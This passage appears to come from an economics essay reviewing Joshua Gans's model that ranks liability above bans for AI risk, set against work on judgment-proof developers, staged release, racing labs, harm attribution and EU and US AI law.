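Legal economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. He showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might do take too little care and engage in risky activities too often. To address this problem for AI, law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller cases where the failure revealed a risk of harm too large to compensate. Developers would then pay for that risk before a disaster that could leave no one to compensate or sue. Gans's model doesn't include such warnings, since an architecture does either its full damage per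 unit or none.

Chen and Hua (2026) model both ordinary and extreme accidents. They find that making AI companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can raise welfare. But when companies can aim research at the extreme risk itself, liability can't produce the efficient outcome, and rules that limit the risk can do better.

### When developers and regulators disagree

Gans cites Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles in support of liability, but they have since changed their position. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they found that neither testing nor regulatory approval was enough without liability, and that cheap mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the optimum even with limited liability. In the 2026 version, they find that liability for realised harm is optimal only if penalties have no cap and developers share society's view of the risk.

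The second condition can easily fail. In the catastrophic example, a developer who thinks the probability of harm is 5% expects to pay 0.5 per unit even under full, uncapped liability. The developer releases the product, and society, which puts the probability at 30%, expects to lose 2. A tax could in principle correct for the developer's optimism, but the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and developers would exaggerate their worry to pay less.

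Large disagreements about AI risk are common. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme AI risks differed by a factor of about 100.

Guerreiro and colleagues instead recommend a two-step policy. When uncertainty is high, the regulator first restricts the product to a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve a wider release or order a withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. In an appendix model where beliefs are shared but penalties are capped, liability fails but this policy still works.

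Gans could fairly reply that he wasn't writing about catastrophes. In the January 2024 draft of his companion paper on the speed of AI adoption, he says that the recent push for regulation concerns job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, and he associates catastrophic risk mainly with artificial general intelligence rather than the AI of the time. He also calls liability "a relatively optimistic practical assumption" and adds that this is one reason why bans are easier to impose. But this reply also means that anyone who cites the ranking to argue against precautions for catastrophic AI is using it outside the range where Gans derived it.

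### How people find out about harm

The case for waiting also depends on whether people learn about a technology by using it. In the companion paper, Gans examines how the prospect of learning should change how fast people adopt a single technology. The answer depends on whether they learn through use or in a laboratory, and on whether they can later give the technology up. In this table, an optimist is someone who would adopt the technology even with no prospect of learning more.

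| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by using | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for some pessimists |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

A new calculation from his formulas assumes that use brings a benefit of 1 and possible damage of 10, and that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. With no learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 10%. If people learn by using and can back out, the limit rises to about 17%, because an early loss provides useful knowledge. (The draft's formula for this limit has a minus sign in the denominator where there should be a plus.) If they can't back out, full adoption at the start is worthwhile only below about 5.5%, and at 10% it is best to start with half adoption.

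So learning by using favours speed, even for a severe harm, but not by enough to justify adoption at 30%. The calculation also assumes that people suffer the damage for one period and then recover. A harm that destroys the ability to respond is irreversible even if someone can switch the technology off.

The advice changes if lab tests can reveal harm before release. Let λ be the probability that the tests expose a harmful technology. Suppose a technology is worth 1, has a 30% prior probability of being harmful, and would do damage of 10 if it is. A clean result then justifies release only if λ is at least 74%. The right policy therefore depends on how good the tests are, which is not part of Gans's ranking.

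In an extension to the main paper, Gans lets research on a path reveal whether it is harmful. The more scientists work on path A, the stronger the evidence that A is safe if they find no harm, and if all of them work on it, that evidence is conclusive. With the catastrophic numbers, an even split would leave each path with an 18% chance of being harmful even after research found no harm, which is still too high for anyone to use it. Considering the first period alone, the planner would do best to put every scientist on one path to learn whether it is harmful, whereas in the main model the planner splits them evenly. Gans doesn't carry the analysis this far, but he agrees that learning about harms in the lab could introduce a "precautionary motive" and make research into harms a priority.

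In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the regulator learns as time passes, and the best path of adoption is gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. Their case for delay weakens if the regulator learns nothing by waiting. Gans argues that laboratory tests work well for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, as many drugs and building materials do, and less well for products that interact with human behaviour. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change how people behave once everyone uses it. Generative AI might discourage students at first and help them later, so a trial would make it look worse than it is.

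A restricted release falls somewhere between the two kinds of learning. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a limited group access to its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues describe it as the kind of trial their model predicts. They say that when they first presented their work, many people found it implausible that firms would hold back a product to learn about its risks. But under their assumptions, developers run larger trials than society would want and then release some products that a planner would withdraw. One company's caution is therefore weak evidence that regulators can leave testing to developers.

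Gans's later paper, *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models a bank and an attacker who both use AI to search for flaws in the bank's software. Early access gives the bank time to make repairs, and liability gives it a reason to use that time. But an attacker who expects quick repairs also hurries, so the extra spending on defence can exceed the harm it prevents, and partial liability can be better than full liability. Depending on the costs of delay, the best policy may be immediate release, staged access or withholding the model. In this model, control over release and liability for harm work together, whereas in the earlier paper they compete.

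### Harm that grows, and research that is dangerous

In another extension, Gans lets harm grow in proportion to quality, which removes the case for doubling down. If each unit of quality causes 1.5 units of damage, the first version of an architecture has a net value of −0.5 and the second −1, so further research makes things worse. If each unit causes 0.6, both versions are worth using. Acemoglu and Lensman find that if damage is large and grows this way, adoption should be slower when technical progress is faster.

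For AI, the answer probably depends on the type of harm. A more capable model may make fewer careless mistakes but also be more useful to someone planning a cyberattack. Doubling down makes sense if the harm is careless mistakes, but it is dangerous if the harm is cyberattacks.

Gans also assumes that research does no damage until somebody uses the result, which is a large part of why he ranks a research ban last. If a model can do serious harm while its developers are training or testing it, a limit on research can prevent harm that a rule about users can't. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, concludes that regulation in advance is urgently needed, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate and reduce the risks of building these models.

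Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, combines several of the missing factors in one model. (He is a different economist from Joshua Gans.) Three labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Training a stronger model is itself dangerous, but safety knowledge accumulates over time and reduces the danger. A catastrophe at one lab destroys what all three stand to gain. Each lab wants to be first and bears only part of the risk it adds.

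In Gans's main scenario, the three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed a common rule on research, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a published scenario, so the result is more informative about the gap between racing and coordination than about the actual danger. Most of that gap comes from the contest to be first. Making every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would lower the chance only to 54%.

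Nothing like this can happen in Gans's model, because its pool of scientists is fixed. He leaves strategic behaviour and international coordination to later work. Gans applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, and he finds that it wouldn't slow the race.

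### Who would make the technology safer

Scientists in Gans's model can raise an architecture's quality but can't reduce its harm. If they could, cutting δ from 10 to 5 in the catastrophic example would save society an expected 1.5 per unit. It would save a user with capped liability nothing, because the user can lose at most 1 either way. Nobody would pay for the improvement unless it brought the harm below the cap. Full liability, or a charge on expected harm, would reward every reduction.

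In Gans's model, harm becomes apparent through use, but someone also has to look for it. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus study a firm that can investigate its product before launch only by taking resources away from development. Once the product is on the market, a regulator can investigate it, fine the firm or ban the product. They find that the rules that lead the regulator to act efficiently leave the firm with no reason to investigate.

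When expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so a firm that finds evidence of harm only exposes itself to a fine. When expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products. A firm could escape the ban by showing exactly how harmful its product is, but the fine would then take all its profit. To get firms to investigate, the law has to make the regulator's later decisions somewhat worse, for example by allowing bans without proof where expected harm is small. Competition makes each firm investigate less, though several firms together may still find out more than one would.

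Gans prefers to wait until harm is known, but his rules give developers a reason not to find out. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator can't see what a developer has learned, and research is irreversible because people who have learned how to build a dangerous technology can't unlearn it. When their regulator learns too, the limit on development should change only in response to the regulator's own evidence, not the developer's growing confidence.

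### Proving who did it

In Gans's model, courts always know which technology did the damage and who used it. Suppose they can prove this only half the time. In the milder example, with δ = 1.5 and μ = 0.2, where only A has worked and everyone knows it is harmful, a user of A's first version now expects to pay 0.5 for something worth 1, and so keeps using it. With h(s) = √s, the share of scientists working on A rises from 8% to 71%. Expected value under liability falls from 0.367 to 0.291, well below the 0.350 under an adoption ban.

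The ranking of liability over bans can reverse within Gans's own range of harm, but it doesn't always. At μ = 0.4, liability still beats the ban by 0.245 to 0.200. But a ban requires proof only that the technology is harmful, while liability requires proof in each case. With leaded petrol, for example, a government could establish that lead was poisoning people without being able to say whose car had poisoned whom.

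In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that liability is hard to establish because many AI labs are secretive about their safety measures and testing. They draw on nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare to propose that developers document their safety work. This duty would apply before any harm occurred, so even a system based on liability would need some regulation in advance.

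### The paper's reception and the law

Other economists have so far made little use of Gans's ranking. Guerreiro and colleagues cite his paper for its result on the ideal tax, but say that such taxes generally fail when developers have private beliefs about risk. Kretschmer and colleagues also supported liability in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023). They urged the European Union to make it the main tool because firms that face liability need to know what data went into a system and how to retrain it after a breach.

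The EU has taken a different course with its AI Act, which bans some uses outright and sets requirements for others in advance. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive, which became law in 2024, covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This makes harm easier to attribute, but the directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, and does not compensate society for broader harm.

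Guerreiro and colleagues describe the United States as relying more on existing tort law, consumer protection and enforcement by sector. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), state lawmakers also introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to AI systems that escape control.
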